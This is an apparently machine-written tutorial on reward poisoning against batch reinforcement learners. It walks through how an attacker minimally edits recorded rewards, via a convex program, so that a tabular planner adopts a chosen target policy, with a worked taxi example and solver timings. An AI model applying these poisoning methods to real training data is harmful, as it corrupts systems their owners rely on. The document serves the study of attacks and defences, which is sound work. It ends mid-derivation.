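# Reward poisoning of batch learners as a convex program

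## What does the attacker change, and what does the learner do with the data?

Reward poisoning is an attack on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. The attacker alters the rewards in the training data so that the program learns the behaviour the attacker chose. A test-time attack instead disturbs what a trained system observes, such as a few pixels of a game screen, and leaves its learned behaviour unchanged.

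A batch learner learns from one fixed data set and collects no more. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied how small a change to the recorded rewards can make such a learner adopt a particular behaviour. For two standard learners, they expressed this problem as a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.

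### States, actions and Q-values

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

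For example, a taxi driver might work from two stands, one at the station and one at the airport. Every hour the driver either stays and picks up local fares, which earns a reward of 1, or drives empty to the other stand, which earns 0. The stands are the states, and staying and moving are the actions. Every transition is certain because the road is always open, but roadworks could make a move succeed only nine times in ten. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes in an hour and 0.81 in two hours.

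A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its Q-value is the discounted reward that the driver can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau}R(s_\tau,a_\tau)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

Under the policy "always stay", staying is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Moving once and then always staying earns nothing in the first hour, and the 10 that follows is discounted by one hour, so moving is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Staying is therefore better at both stands.

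Nobody has to sum infinite series to find the best policy. Let $V^{*}(s')$ stand for the highest Q-value that any action offers in state $s'$ under an optimal policy. The Q-values of that policy then satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}V^{*}(s')\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

which splits the worth of an action into the reward now and the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state follows. For the taxi it reads $10 = 1 + 0.9\cdot 10$ for staying and $9 = 0 + 0.9\cdot 10$ for moving. A program can solve it by value iteration: start with every Q-value at zero, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat. The value of staying climbs from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and on towards 10, and each pass shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$. Once the rewards and transitions are known, then, learning reduces to planning, as the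 survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

### A learner that fits a model and trusts it

A batch learner is given a data set of $T$ records $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s'_t)$ instead of $P$ and $R$. Each record contains a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the next state. For the taxi, four records can cover every pair of state and action. Staying at the station or the airport gives reward 1 and leaves the taxi where it is, while moving gives reward 0 and takes it to the other place. Ma and colleagues use this process as their first test case, with the states labelled A and B.

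The learner works in two steps. First it fits a model. For the transitions it takes the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the probabilities under which the recorded next states were most likely to occur. For the rewards it takes the least-squares estimate, the function with the smallest sum of squared differences from the recorded rewards:

$$\hat P \in \arg\max_{P}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P(s'_t\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad \hat R = \arg\min_{R}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r_t - R(s_t,a_t)\big)^2.$$

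With finitely many states and actions, the learner computes $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ by counting and averaging. $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the share of the records for the pair $(s,a)$ that lead to $s'$, and $\hat R(s,a)$ is the average reward in those records. If the data contain ten attempts to drive to the airport and nine of them arrived, the fitted probability of arrival is 0.9. If three recorded hours of waiting there earned rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the fitted reward for waiting is 1. Every state-action pair has to appear in the data at least once, or these estimates are undefined.

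In the second step, the learner computes a policy that maximises the expected discounted reward under $\hat P$ and $\hat R$. It is called a certainty-equivalence planner because it treats these estimates as if they were certain. It relies on an average over one record as much as on an average over a thousand, and it has no way to detect unusual rewards. The second learner, the linear-quadratic regulator, follows the same two steps for systems with continuous states, such as a moving vehicle. It fits linear dynamics and a quadratic loss, then computes the best control rule for the fitted model.

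### What the attacker knows, edits and wants

The attacker in Ma and colleagues has the original data set and knows the learner's algorithm, including how it fits its model. If several transition models explain the data equally well, the attacker also knows which one the learner will pick. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) describe full knowledge of the original rewards and transitions as the standard assumption in this literature, although their own attacker doesn't need to know the details of the learner's algorithm.

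The attacker may replace any recorded reward with any real number, turning the original list of rewards $\mathbf r^0$ into a poisoned list $\mathbf r$. It cannot change the recorded states, actions or next states.

As for the goal, the attacker has chosen a target policy, written $\pi^\dagger$, and wants it to be the only optimal policy in the model that the learner fits. Among all edits that achieve this, the attacker wants the cheapest. The attack cost is $\lVert\mathbf r - \mathbf r^0\rVert_\alpha$, a norm of the changes. A norm is a rule for measuring the overall size of a list of numbers, and the parameter $\alpha$ selects the rule:

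$$\lVert \mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\rVert_\alpha = \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}|r_t-r^0_t|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the total absolute change, with $\alpha=2$ the Euclidean length, and with $\alpha=\infty$ the largest single change. Suppose the attacker wants the taxi to move every hour and swaps the rewards of 0 and 1 in all four records. The fitted Q-values swap too, to 10 for moving and 9 for staying, so the learner plans to drive back and forth forever. Each reward has changed by 1, so the edit has size 4 in the 1-norm, 2 in the 2-norm and 1 in the $\infty$-norm.

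A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, thought it "pretty obvious" that full control over the rewards lets an attacker change the policy in any way. This is correct for a tabular learner, so the important question in the formulation is how close the altered rewards can stay to the original data while the attack still succeeds.

### The origin in bandit poisoning

Early work on data poisoning dealt with supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples. Later work turned to bandits, which are decision problems where the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and collects a reward, and its actions do not influence what comes next. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) attacked two popular bandit algorithms by altering the reward signals, without knowing each arm's true average reward.

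The batch version appeared in the same year, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes a news website that logs which readers click on which articles during the day and updates its recommendations at night. An attacker who breaks in before the update can edit the logged clicks so that the site shows a chosen article to a chosen kind of reader the next morning. The attacker minimises the sum of squared changes, subject to the chosen article's score exceeding every other article's by a margin. The scores depend linearly on the logged rewards, so this is a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, set up the same kind of program for bandits that have no information about the reader.

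An additional outside reviewer, asked by the NeurIPS 2019 area chair for an opinion, thought the paper "looks like an extension of the previous work on data poisoning attacks", from bandits to reinforcement learning. That is a fair description of the attacker's side of the problem, which has the same kind of edit and the same cost function. But the attacker now has to account for a victim that solves an optimisation problem of its own. The news site compares a handful of scores and shows the article with the highest, whereas a planner's choice in one state depends on the rewards in every state it may reach later, so an edited reward at the airport can change what the taxi does at the station.

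Later work has kept the attacker's goal but studied a different kind of learner. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, for example, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study when an attacker can force a target policy on a learner that keeps collecting data.

### One optimisation inside another

Written out, the attack of Ma and colleagues is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\mathbf r,\,\hat R}\quad & \lVert \mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\rVert_\alpha\\
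\text{subject to}\quad & \hat R=\arg\min_R\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r_t-R(s_t,a_t)\big)^2,\\
& \{\pi^\dagger\}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\hat P}\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau\hat R\big(s_\tau,\pi(s_\tau)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the attacker's objective. In the second, the learner fits rewards to the data, and in the third it plans with them. The braces around $\pi^\dagger$ mean that the target policy must be the only optimal one. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the notation didn't make clear who controls which variable. The attacker controls only $\mathbf r$. The learner estimates $\hat R$ from $\mathbf r$ and then computes its policy from $\hat R$.

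Such problems are called bilevel programs or Stackelberg games. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces them to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a large company that sets its output knowing how a smaller rival will respond. The large company is the leader and the rival is the follower. In reward poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the learner is the follower.

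If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader's result depends on which one the follower picks, and Salas calls the problem ill-posed until a convention settles that choice. In the taxi example, changing all four rewards to 0.5 is an edit of size 1 in the 2-norm, and it makes every policy earn the same. A learner that breaks ties in the attacker's favor would then move every hour, but nothing guarantees that it will break them that way. Any edit that makes moving strictly better is larger than 1, and there is always a slightly smaller one closer to the tie, so no smallest edit exists. For the tabular planner, Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the target action to win by a fixed margin $\varepsilon$.

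Computation is the greater worry. For the simplest bilevel programs, in which both levels are linear, deciding whether the leader can reach a given objective value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proves that this holds even when the leader controls a single number between 0 and 1. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) shows that bilevel programs built from polynomials can be harder still, one level above NP in the standard ranking of difficulty.

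The difficulty comes from the shape of the feasible set, which is the set of all choices that satisfy the constraints. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not in a ring. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set. Every local minimum of such a program is global, so a solver that keeps lowering the function's value cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. The feasible set of a linear bilevel program is a union of flat-sided pieces, one for each combination of the follower's constraints that can hold with equality at the follower's optimum. With $m$ such constraints there can be up to $2^m$ pieces, and their union is generally not convex.

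For the tabular planner, the attacker's and learner's problems reduce to one convex program, largely because the attacker cannot change part of the learner's model. The attacker's cost function is convex because every norm is convex, so any difficulty must come from the requirement that the learner choose $\pi^\dagger$. Taken literally, that requirement means comparing $\pi^\dagger$ with every other policy. Rakhsha and colleagues count $|A|^{|S|}-1$ such policies for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, which is more than a million for two actions and twenty states.

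### Why the fitted transitions stay fixed

The fitted transition probabilities $\hat P$ depend only on the states, actions and next states in the data, so an attacker who edits only rewards does not change them. The attacker can therefore compute $\hat P$ once from the original data and treat it as constant.

This matters because the Bellman equation multiplies transition probabilities by Q-values, which are unknowns in the attacker's problem since they change with the rewards. A constant times an unknown is linear, and linear equations define convex sets. An equation containing a product of two unknowns can define a nonconvex set. For example, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both satisfy $xy = 1$, but their midpoint $(1.25, 1.25)$ gives 1.5625.

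Rakhsha and colleagues met this obstacle when they let the attacker edit transitions as well as rewards, which made the constraints non-linear and the problem non-convex. They recover convexity if the attacker does not change the rewards or transitions of the target pairs, meaning each state together with the action that $\pi^\dagger$ takes there. The value of following $\pi^\dagger$ from any state is then constant, so the transition probabilities that the attacker can still edit are again multiplied by constants.

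The same separation holds for the linear-quadratic regulator, which fits its dynamics matrices to the recorded states and controls and uses the rewards only to fit its loss. The attacker could not rely on this separation against a learner whose estimate of the dynamics also depended on the rewards, for instance because it gave more weight to records with high rewards.

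## Why is forcing a policy on a tabular planner a convex program?

The attacker cannot change the fitted transition probabilities, so the recorded rewards affect the learner's policy through only two steps. The learner fits a reward to each state-action pair, then plans with the fitted rewards. If linear equations and inequalities describe both steps, the feasible set is convex and the bilevel program becomes a single convex program. The fitting step is already linear. The planning step contains a maximum, which is not linear, but the attacker's margin makes it possible to remove the maximum.

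### From recorded rewards to fitted rewards

Write $T_{s,a}$ for the set of records that contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ for the number of those records. The fitted reward is the average over these records:

$$\hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{t\in T_{s,a}}r_t.$$

The attacker can neither add nor delete records, so $1/N(s,a)$ is a constant and the equation is linear in the rewards.

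The learner uses only the average of a pair's recorded rewards, so the attacker can choose how to spread an edit over the records. For example, the three recorded hours of waiting at the airport have rewards of 1, 0 and 2. To raise their average from 1 to 2, the attacker can add 3 to one record or 1 to each. Both edits have size 3 in the 1-norm. The edit to one record also has size 3 in the 2-norm and the $\infty$-norm, while the even edit has size $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ in the 2-norm and 1 in the $\infty$-norm.

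Ma and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If an edit changes the records of a pair by different amounts, replacing each of those amounts with their average leaves the fitted reward as it was and never increases the norm, for any $\alpha\ge1$. Some optimal edit therefore shifts all the records of a pair by the same amount, $\psi(s,a)$. The attacker can search over one number for each pair instead of one for each record, and for finite $\alpha$ the cost becomes

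$$\Big(\sum_{s,a}N(s,a)\,|\psi(s,a)|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=\infty$ it is the largest $|\psi(s,a)|$.

### Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation

In the Bellman equation for the fitted model, the value of the next state $s'$ is its largest Q-value, $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Because of this maximum, the combinations of rewards and Q-values that satisfy the equation do not form a convex set. In the taxi example, the original rewards give Q-values of 10 for staying and 9 for moving, and the swapped rewards give 9 and 10. Halfway between these two solutions, every reward is 0.5 and every Q-value is 9.5. But when every reward is 0.5, the equation gives Q-values of $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, so the halfway point is not a solution.

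The attacker, however, is not interested in all solutions. It wants only those in which the target action wins by the margin $\varepsilon>0$ in every state:

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).$$

Each of these inequalities is linear, and together they cut out a convex region of Q-tables with flat sides. Everywhere in that region, the largest Q-value in state $s'$ is the one for the target action. So the attacker can write $Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$ in place of the maximum:

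$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Since $\gamma$ and $\hat P$ are constants, this equation is linear in $\hat R$ and $Q$.

The new equation works only together with the margin constraint. By itself, it gives the Q-values of a learner that follows $\pi^\dagger$ from the next step on, even if $\pi^\dagger$ is not optimal. With the taxi's original rewards and the target "always move", it gives 0 for moving and 1 for staying, while the optimal values are 9 and 10. Staying has the higher value, which violates the margin constraint, so the program correctly excludes the original rewards.

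When a Q-table satisfies both conditions, it also solves the original Bellman equation. The learner will arrive at this table because the equation has exactly one solution for each reward table, and value iteration converges to it. To prove uniqueness, suppose that two Q-tables solve the equation for the same rewards, and let $D$ be the largest difference between their entries. The maxima in any state then differ by at most $D$, so the right-hand sides of the equation differ by at most $\gamma D$. The left-hand sides are the Q-tables themselves, so $D\le\gamma D$. Since $\gamma<1$, $D$ must be zero, and the two Q-tables are identical.

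The margin also makes $\pi^\dagger$ the only optimal policy. Any other policy $\pi$ differs from $\pi^\dagger$ in at least one state $s$. Even if $\pi$ acts optimally after that, its return from $s$ is at most $Q(s,\pi(s))$, which is at least $\varepsilon$ less than the return of $\pi^\dagger$. The attacker therefore needs only one inequality for each state and non-target action, instead of having to compare whole policies. With twenty states and two actions in each, 20 inequalities rule out more than a million policies.

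### The full program

Put together, the attacker's problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\mathbf r,\,\hat R,\,Q}\quad & \lVert\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\rVert_\alpha\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{t\in T_{s,a}}r_t && \text{for all } s,a,\\
& Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a) && \text{for all } s,a,\\
& Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon && \text{for all } s,\ a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).
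\end{aligned}
$$

The unknowns are the $T$ recorded rewards, the $|S||A|$ fitted rewards and the $|S||A|$ Q-values. They must satisfy $2|S||A|$ linear equations and $|S|(|A|-1)$ linear inequalities. The taxi problem has 12 unknowns, 8 equations and 2 inequalities.

Linear constraints define a convex set, and the cost is convex when $\alpha\ge1$. When $\alpha<1$, the cost is neither a norm nor convex. With $\alpha=1/2$, for instance, the edits $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have cost 1, but the edit halfway between them, $(0.5,0.5)$, has cost 2.

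The derivation changes the problem in one way. The original bilevel program accepts any reward table that makes $\pi^\dagger$ the only optimal policy, however small the margin, whereas the convex program requires a margin of at least $\varepsilon$. As Ma and colleagues point out, the convex program's feasible set is a subset of the original one, so its best edit can be larger than the original problem requires. Once the attacker has fixed $\varepsilon$, replacing the maximum does not change the problem further, because the feasible reward tables are exactly those with a margin of at least $\varepsilon$.

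### Why every target policy has a solution

Ma and colleagues proved that the convex program is always feasible when the attacker may record any real number as a reward. This means that some choice of the unknowns satisfies all the constraints, which convexity alone does not guarantee. Their proof uses a one-to-one map between reward tables and Q-tables.

One direction of the map is already in place, since each reward table leads to exactly one Q-table. For the other direction, take any Q-table at all and solve the Bellman equation for the rewards:

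$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\Big(\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a).$$

This formula requires no iteration and works for every table. The attacker can thus choose the Q-values first and calculate the rewards that produce them. A simple choice is to give every target pair a Q-value of $\varepsilon$ and every non-target pair a Q-value of 0. The margin is then exactly $\varepsilon$ in every state. The largest Q-value in each state is also $\varepsilon$, so the sum in the formula equals $\varepsilon$ no matter what the transition probabilities are, and the rewards come out as

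$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon & \text{if } a=\pi^\dagger(s),\\ -\gamma\,\varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker writes these values into all the records of the corresponding pairs, and every constraint holds.

For the taxi with $\varepsilon=1$ and the target "always move", this recipe sets the reward to 0.1 for moving and $-0.9$ for staying. A driver who always moves collects $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$, and a driver who stays for one hour first collects $-0.9+0.9\cdot1=0$. The attack succeeds, but its 2-norm is $\sqrt{2\cdot1.9^2+2\cdot0.1^2}\approx2.69$. The recipe ignores the original rewards, so it shows only that some successful edit exists. Solving the convex program gives the smallest one.

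Feasibility also guarantees that a smallest edit exists, because the feasible set includes its boundary (the margin constraints use $\ge$ rather than $>$) and the objective grows without limit as the rewards move away from $\mathbf r^0$. Without the margin, edits could come ever closer to a tie, and there would be no smallest one.

The proof assumes that the attacker can choose any reward, even an implausible one such as $-0.9$ for an hour of local fares, and can set the reward of each pair in the table independently. For learners with linear features and bounded rewards, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need a convex quadratic program just to decide whether an attacker can force a given policy at low cost.

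### Eliminating the Q-values

The linear equations determine $\hat R$ and $Q$ completely once the attacker has chosen the recorded rewards, so the attacker can solve them in advance and work with a smaller program. Let $V^\dagger(s)=Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$ be the value of following the target policy from state $s$, and let $R^\dagger$ be the list of fitted rewards for the target pairs, one for each state. Let $P^\dagger$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ contains the transition probabilities under the target action. For the target pairs, the linear Bellman equation reads $V^\dagger=R^\dagger+\gamma P^\dagger V^\dagger$, and its solution is

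$$V^\dagger=(I-\gamma P^\dagger)^{-1}R^\dagger.$$

The inverse exists because the series $I+\gamma P^\dagger+\gamma^2(P^\dagger)^2+\dots$ converges to it. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the discounted number of times a learner that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi^\dagger$ visits $s'$. A taxi that starts at the station and always moves is there in hours 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives $1+0.81+0.6561+\dots\approx5.26$ discounted visits to the station. The discounted visits to both places total 10, so the other 4.74 are to the airport.

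For a non-target pair $(s,a)$, the Q-value is $R(s,a)+\gamma\hat P(s,a)\cdot V^\dagger$, where $\hat P(s,a)$ is the list of transition probabilities for that pair and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Here and below, $R$ without a hat is shorthand for the poisoned fitted rewards. The margin constraint becomes

$$V^\dagger(s)-R(s,a)-\gamma\,\hat P(s,a)\cdot V^\dagger\ \ge\ \varepsilon.$$

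In words, a learner that takes one detour from the target policy and then returns to it must lose at least $\varepsilon$.

With one shift $\psi(s,a)$ for each pair, added to the reward $\hat R^0(s,a)$ that the learner would have fitted to the original data, the whole attack on the tabular planner is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\psi}\quad & \Big(\sum_{s,a}N(s,a)\,|\psi(s,a)|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}\\
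\text{subject to}\quad & V^\dagger(s)-R(s,a)-\gamma\,\hat P(s,a)\cdot V^\dagger\ge\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } s,\ a\ne\pi^\dagger(s),\\
\text{where}\quad & R=\hat R^0+\psi,\qquad V^\dagger=(I-\gamma P^\dagger)^{-1}R^\dagger.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line only defines abbreviations, so it adds no unknowns. This reduced program has $|S||A|$ unknowns and $|S|(|A|-1)$ inequalities, however many records the data set contains. With twenty states, two actions and a thousand records, the full program has 1,080 unknowns, 80 equations and 20 inequalities, while the reduced program has 40 unknowns and 20 inequalities.

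A non-target reward $R(s,a)$ appears only in the inequality for $(s,a)$. A target reward can appear in all the inequalities, because it contributes to the value of every state from which $\pi^\dagger$ leads to it. An edit at the airport can therefore change what the taxi does at the station, so the attacker has to solve for all the rewards together. When Rakhsha and colleagues keep the target pairs unchanged, the inequalities no longer share any unknowns, and each non-target pair can be solved separately.

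The reduced form can be slower to solve for large problems because the inverse matrix usually has few zeros. In many environments an action leads to only a few states, so most entries of $\hat P$ are zero and a solver can skip them. Keeping $V^\dagger$ as $|S|$ extra unknowns with $|S|$ extra equations lets the solver do this.

### Which kind of solver each norm needs

Under the 1-norm, the attack can be written as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are all linear. The absolute values in the cost are not linear, and the standard way to remove them is to add an unknown $u_t$ for each record, require $-u_t\le r_t-r^0_t\le u_t$, and minimise the sum of the $u_t$. At the minimum, each $u_t$ equals $|r_t-r^0_t|$. For the $\infty$-norm, the attacker instead minimises a single unknown $u$ that bounds all the absolute changes.

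Under the 2-norm, the attacker can minimise the sum of squared changes instead of its square root, since the same edit minimises both. That gives a quadratic program with linear constraints, as in the earlier attack on the news website. Its solution is unique, because the edit halfway between two different edits of equal Euclidean length is always shorter than either. Under the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm, several edits can tie for smallest. Any other $\alpha\ge1$ also gives a convex program, though it needs a more general solver.

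Standard algorithms solve linear programs and convex quadratic programs in polynomial time. Bilevel linear programs are NP-complete in general, so the structure of the tabular planner greatly reduces the computation an attacker needs. Ma and colleagues wrote their attacks in CVXPY, a Python library that takes a convex program in nearly its mathematical form and passes it to a suitable solver.

The linear structure carries over to attacks on groups of learners. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies several learners that act at the same time and learn from a shared data set. The attacker wants each learner's target action to beat the alternatives by a margin whatever the other learners do. In the simplest case, with a single decision and learners that treat their estimates as exact, each condition compares two averages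 of recorded rewards. Measuring the attacker's changes in the 1-norm then gives a linear program whose unknowns are the recorded rewards, one for each learner in each record.

The group version is also harder because the attacker needs a comparison for every combination of the other learners' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of learners. Every combination also has to occur in the data. Wu and colleagues proved that if one is missing, the attack cannot work on some learners. Their attacker may also have to keep rewards between $-b$ and $b$. In the simplest case, the attack is then feasible for margins up to $2b$, which the attacker reaches by recording $b$ for the target action and $-b$ for everything else. A larger margin is impossible because two averages within these limits cannot differ by more than $2b$.

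### The taxi problem solved by hand

The taxi's reduced program is small enough to solve by hand. The attacker wants the taxi to move every hour, with a margin of $\varepsilon=1$, and measures the change in rewards in the 2-norm. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for staying at the station and at the airport, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the rewards for leaving them. The original data has one record for each state-action pair, with $x_1=x_2=1$ and $y_1=y_2=0$.

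Under the target policy the taxi alternates between the stands, so the values of starting at the station and at the airport satisfy

$$V_1=y_1+0.9\,V_2,\qquad V_2=y_2+0.9\,V_1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V_1=(y_1+0.9\,y_2)/0.19$, and $V_2$ follows by exchanging $y_1$ and $y_2$. A taxi that stays at the station for an hour is still at the station afterwards, so the constraint for that detour is $V_1-x_1-0.9\,V_1\ge1$, or $0.1\,V_1-x_1\ge1$. After inserting the values, the two constraints are

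$$\frac{10\,y_1+9\,y_2}{19}-x_1\ge1,\qquad \frac{9\,y_1+10\,y_2}{19}-x_2\ge1.$$

The reward for leaving the airport affects the decision at the station almost as much as the reward for leaving the station does, because a taxi that keeps moving soon collects both.

Adding the two inequalities gives a simpler condition that every successful edit must meet:

$$y_1+y_2-x_1-x_2\ge2.$$

With the original rewards the left-hand side is $-2$, so the attacker has to raise it by at least 4. Changing a single reward moves the left-hand side by at most the same amount, so the four absolute changes must add up to at least 4. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the changes are equal in size, so each reward should change by 1. This is the earlier swap of the rewards 0 and 1, and the Euclidean norm of the change is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$.

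This argument used only the sum of the constraints, so we still need to check each one. With $y_1=y_2=1$ and $x_1=x_2=0$, both left-hand sides equal $19/19-0=1$, exactly the required margin. The swap of 0s and 1s is therefore feasible, and every other feasible edit changes the rewards more. The learner's Q-values at both stands change as follows.

| Action | Original reward | Original Q-value | Poisoned reward | Poisoned Q-value |
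|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | $1+0.9\cdot10=10$ | 0 | $0+0.9\cdot10=9$ |
| Move | 0 | $0+0.9\cdot10=9$ | 1 | $1+0.9\cdot10=10$ |

Ma and colleagues solved the same problem numerically and obtained the same rewards and objective value. They then ran the learner's value iteration on both data sets, starting from Q-values of zero. The Q-values converged to a point where staying is better with the original data, and to a point exactly on the edge of the region where moving is better by at least 1 with the poisoned data. An optimal edit must lead to the edge of that region unless the original data already lead to a point inside it. If every constraint had slack, the attacker could make the edit smaller by moving all the rewards slightly back towards their original values.

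### How long the computation takes

Rakhsha and colleagues timed several attacks on a chain of states where the learner can go left or right and the attacker wants it always to go right. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the learner to a random state. The discount factor was 0.99, the cost was the $\infty$-norm, and each time was averaged over five runs.

| What the attacker may edit | 4 states | 20 states | 50 states | 100 states |
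|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.14 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, non-target pairs only | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 0.60 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 14.98 s | 46.02 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions | 8.35 s | 42.45 s | 116.01 s | 273.20 s |

The problems in the first two rows are convex programs. For the other two, Rakhsha and colleagues used a heuristic that solves a convex program many times from different starting models and keeps the smallest edit it finds, which may not be the smallest possible. At 100 states, the attack on both rewards and transitions took about 450 times as long as the attack on rewards alone. Changing transitions as well can still be worthwhile, since the edits the heuristic found were often much smaller than those of the reward-only attack.

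These times are for a slightly different program. Rakhsha and colleagues place the margin on a policy's overall score, a discounted average of its rewards from a given distribution of starting states, rather than on the Q-values in each state. Their attacker also compares $\pi^\dagger$ only with its neighbour policies, which differ from it in a single state, rather than with every other policy, of which there are about $10^{30}$ for 100 states and two actions.

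If $\pi^\dagger$ outscores each of its neighbours by some margin, it outscores every other policy by at least that margin. Outscoring the neighbours already makes $\pi^\dagger$ the only optimal policy. So if a policy differs from $\pi^\dagger$ in several states, switching back to the target action in at least one of them raises its score. Repeating this step leads to a neighbour of $\pi^\dagger$ with a higher score than the original policy. The argument assumes that every policy visits every state, which the random moves in the chain guarantee.

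Each non-target pair has one neighbour, and with fixed transitions each neighbour's score is a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. The program therefore has as many unknowns and inequalities as the reduced program with a margin on the Q-values, so the solve times should be similar.

A hundred states is a small problem, and the reward-only attack took more than four times as long with 100 states as with 50. With 10,000 states and two actions, the reduced program would have 10,000 inequalities with up to 10,001 coefficients each, or about 100 million in total. If each action leads to at most ten states, keeping $V^\dagger$ as a separate set of unknowns cuts this to a few hundred thousand.

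## How do the margin and the norm shape the attack?

The attacker chooses the margin $\varepsilon$ and the norm parameter $\alpha$ before solving the program. The program is convex for every $\varepsilon>0$ and $\alpha\ge1$, so neither choice makes the best edit hard to find. The two numbers determine how large that edit is, how much noise it can withstand and which records it changes.

### Why the attacker needs a margin

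If the attacker requires only that the target action be strictly better than the others in every state, by any amount, then there is no smallest successful edit. The gaps between the Q-values vary continuously with the rewards, so all the changes in any successful edit can be shrunk by the same small percentage while keeping every gap positive. The shrunken edit still works and is smaller in every norm. The only exception is a data set from which the learner would adopt $\pi^\dagger$ anyway, where the best edit is to change nothing.

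The strict inequalities define an open set, which does not contain its boundary, and the point closest to the original rewards lies on that boundary. For the taxi, that point is the tie in which all four rewards are 0.5. The margin that Ma and colleagues require replaces the open set with a closed one, so a smallest edit exists.

### What a larger margin costs

For a general margin $\varepsilon$, the taxi's two constraints add up to $y_1+y_2-x_1-x_2\ge2\varepsilon$. By the same argument as for $\varepsilon=1$, the absolute changes must total at least $2(1+\varepsilon)$. Splitting this total evenly over the four rewards gives the smallest edit in all three norms.

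| Margin | 1-norm | 2-norm | $\infty$-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General $\varepsilon$ | $2(1+\varepsilon)$ | $1+\varepsilon$ | $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ |
| $\varepsilon$ close to 0 | just over 2 | just over 1 | just over 0.5 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $\varepsilon=3$ | 8 | 4 | 2 |

With $\varepsilon=1$, half of the cost goes into bringing the two actions level and half into the margin.

In any tabular problem, the attacker can widen all the gaps at once by adding $\delta/2$ to every target reward and subtracting $\delta/2$ from every non-target reward. The higher target rewards raise the value $V^\dagger$ of every state by $\frac{\delta/2}{1-\gamma}$. A detour from the target policy gives up this increase for one step and gets it back, discounted, from the next step on, so the loss from the detour grows by

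$$\frac{\delta/2}{1-\gamma}-\gamma\,\frac{\delta/2}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

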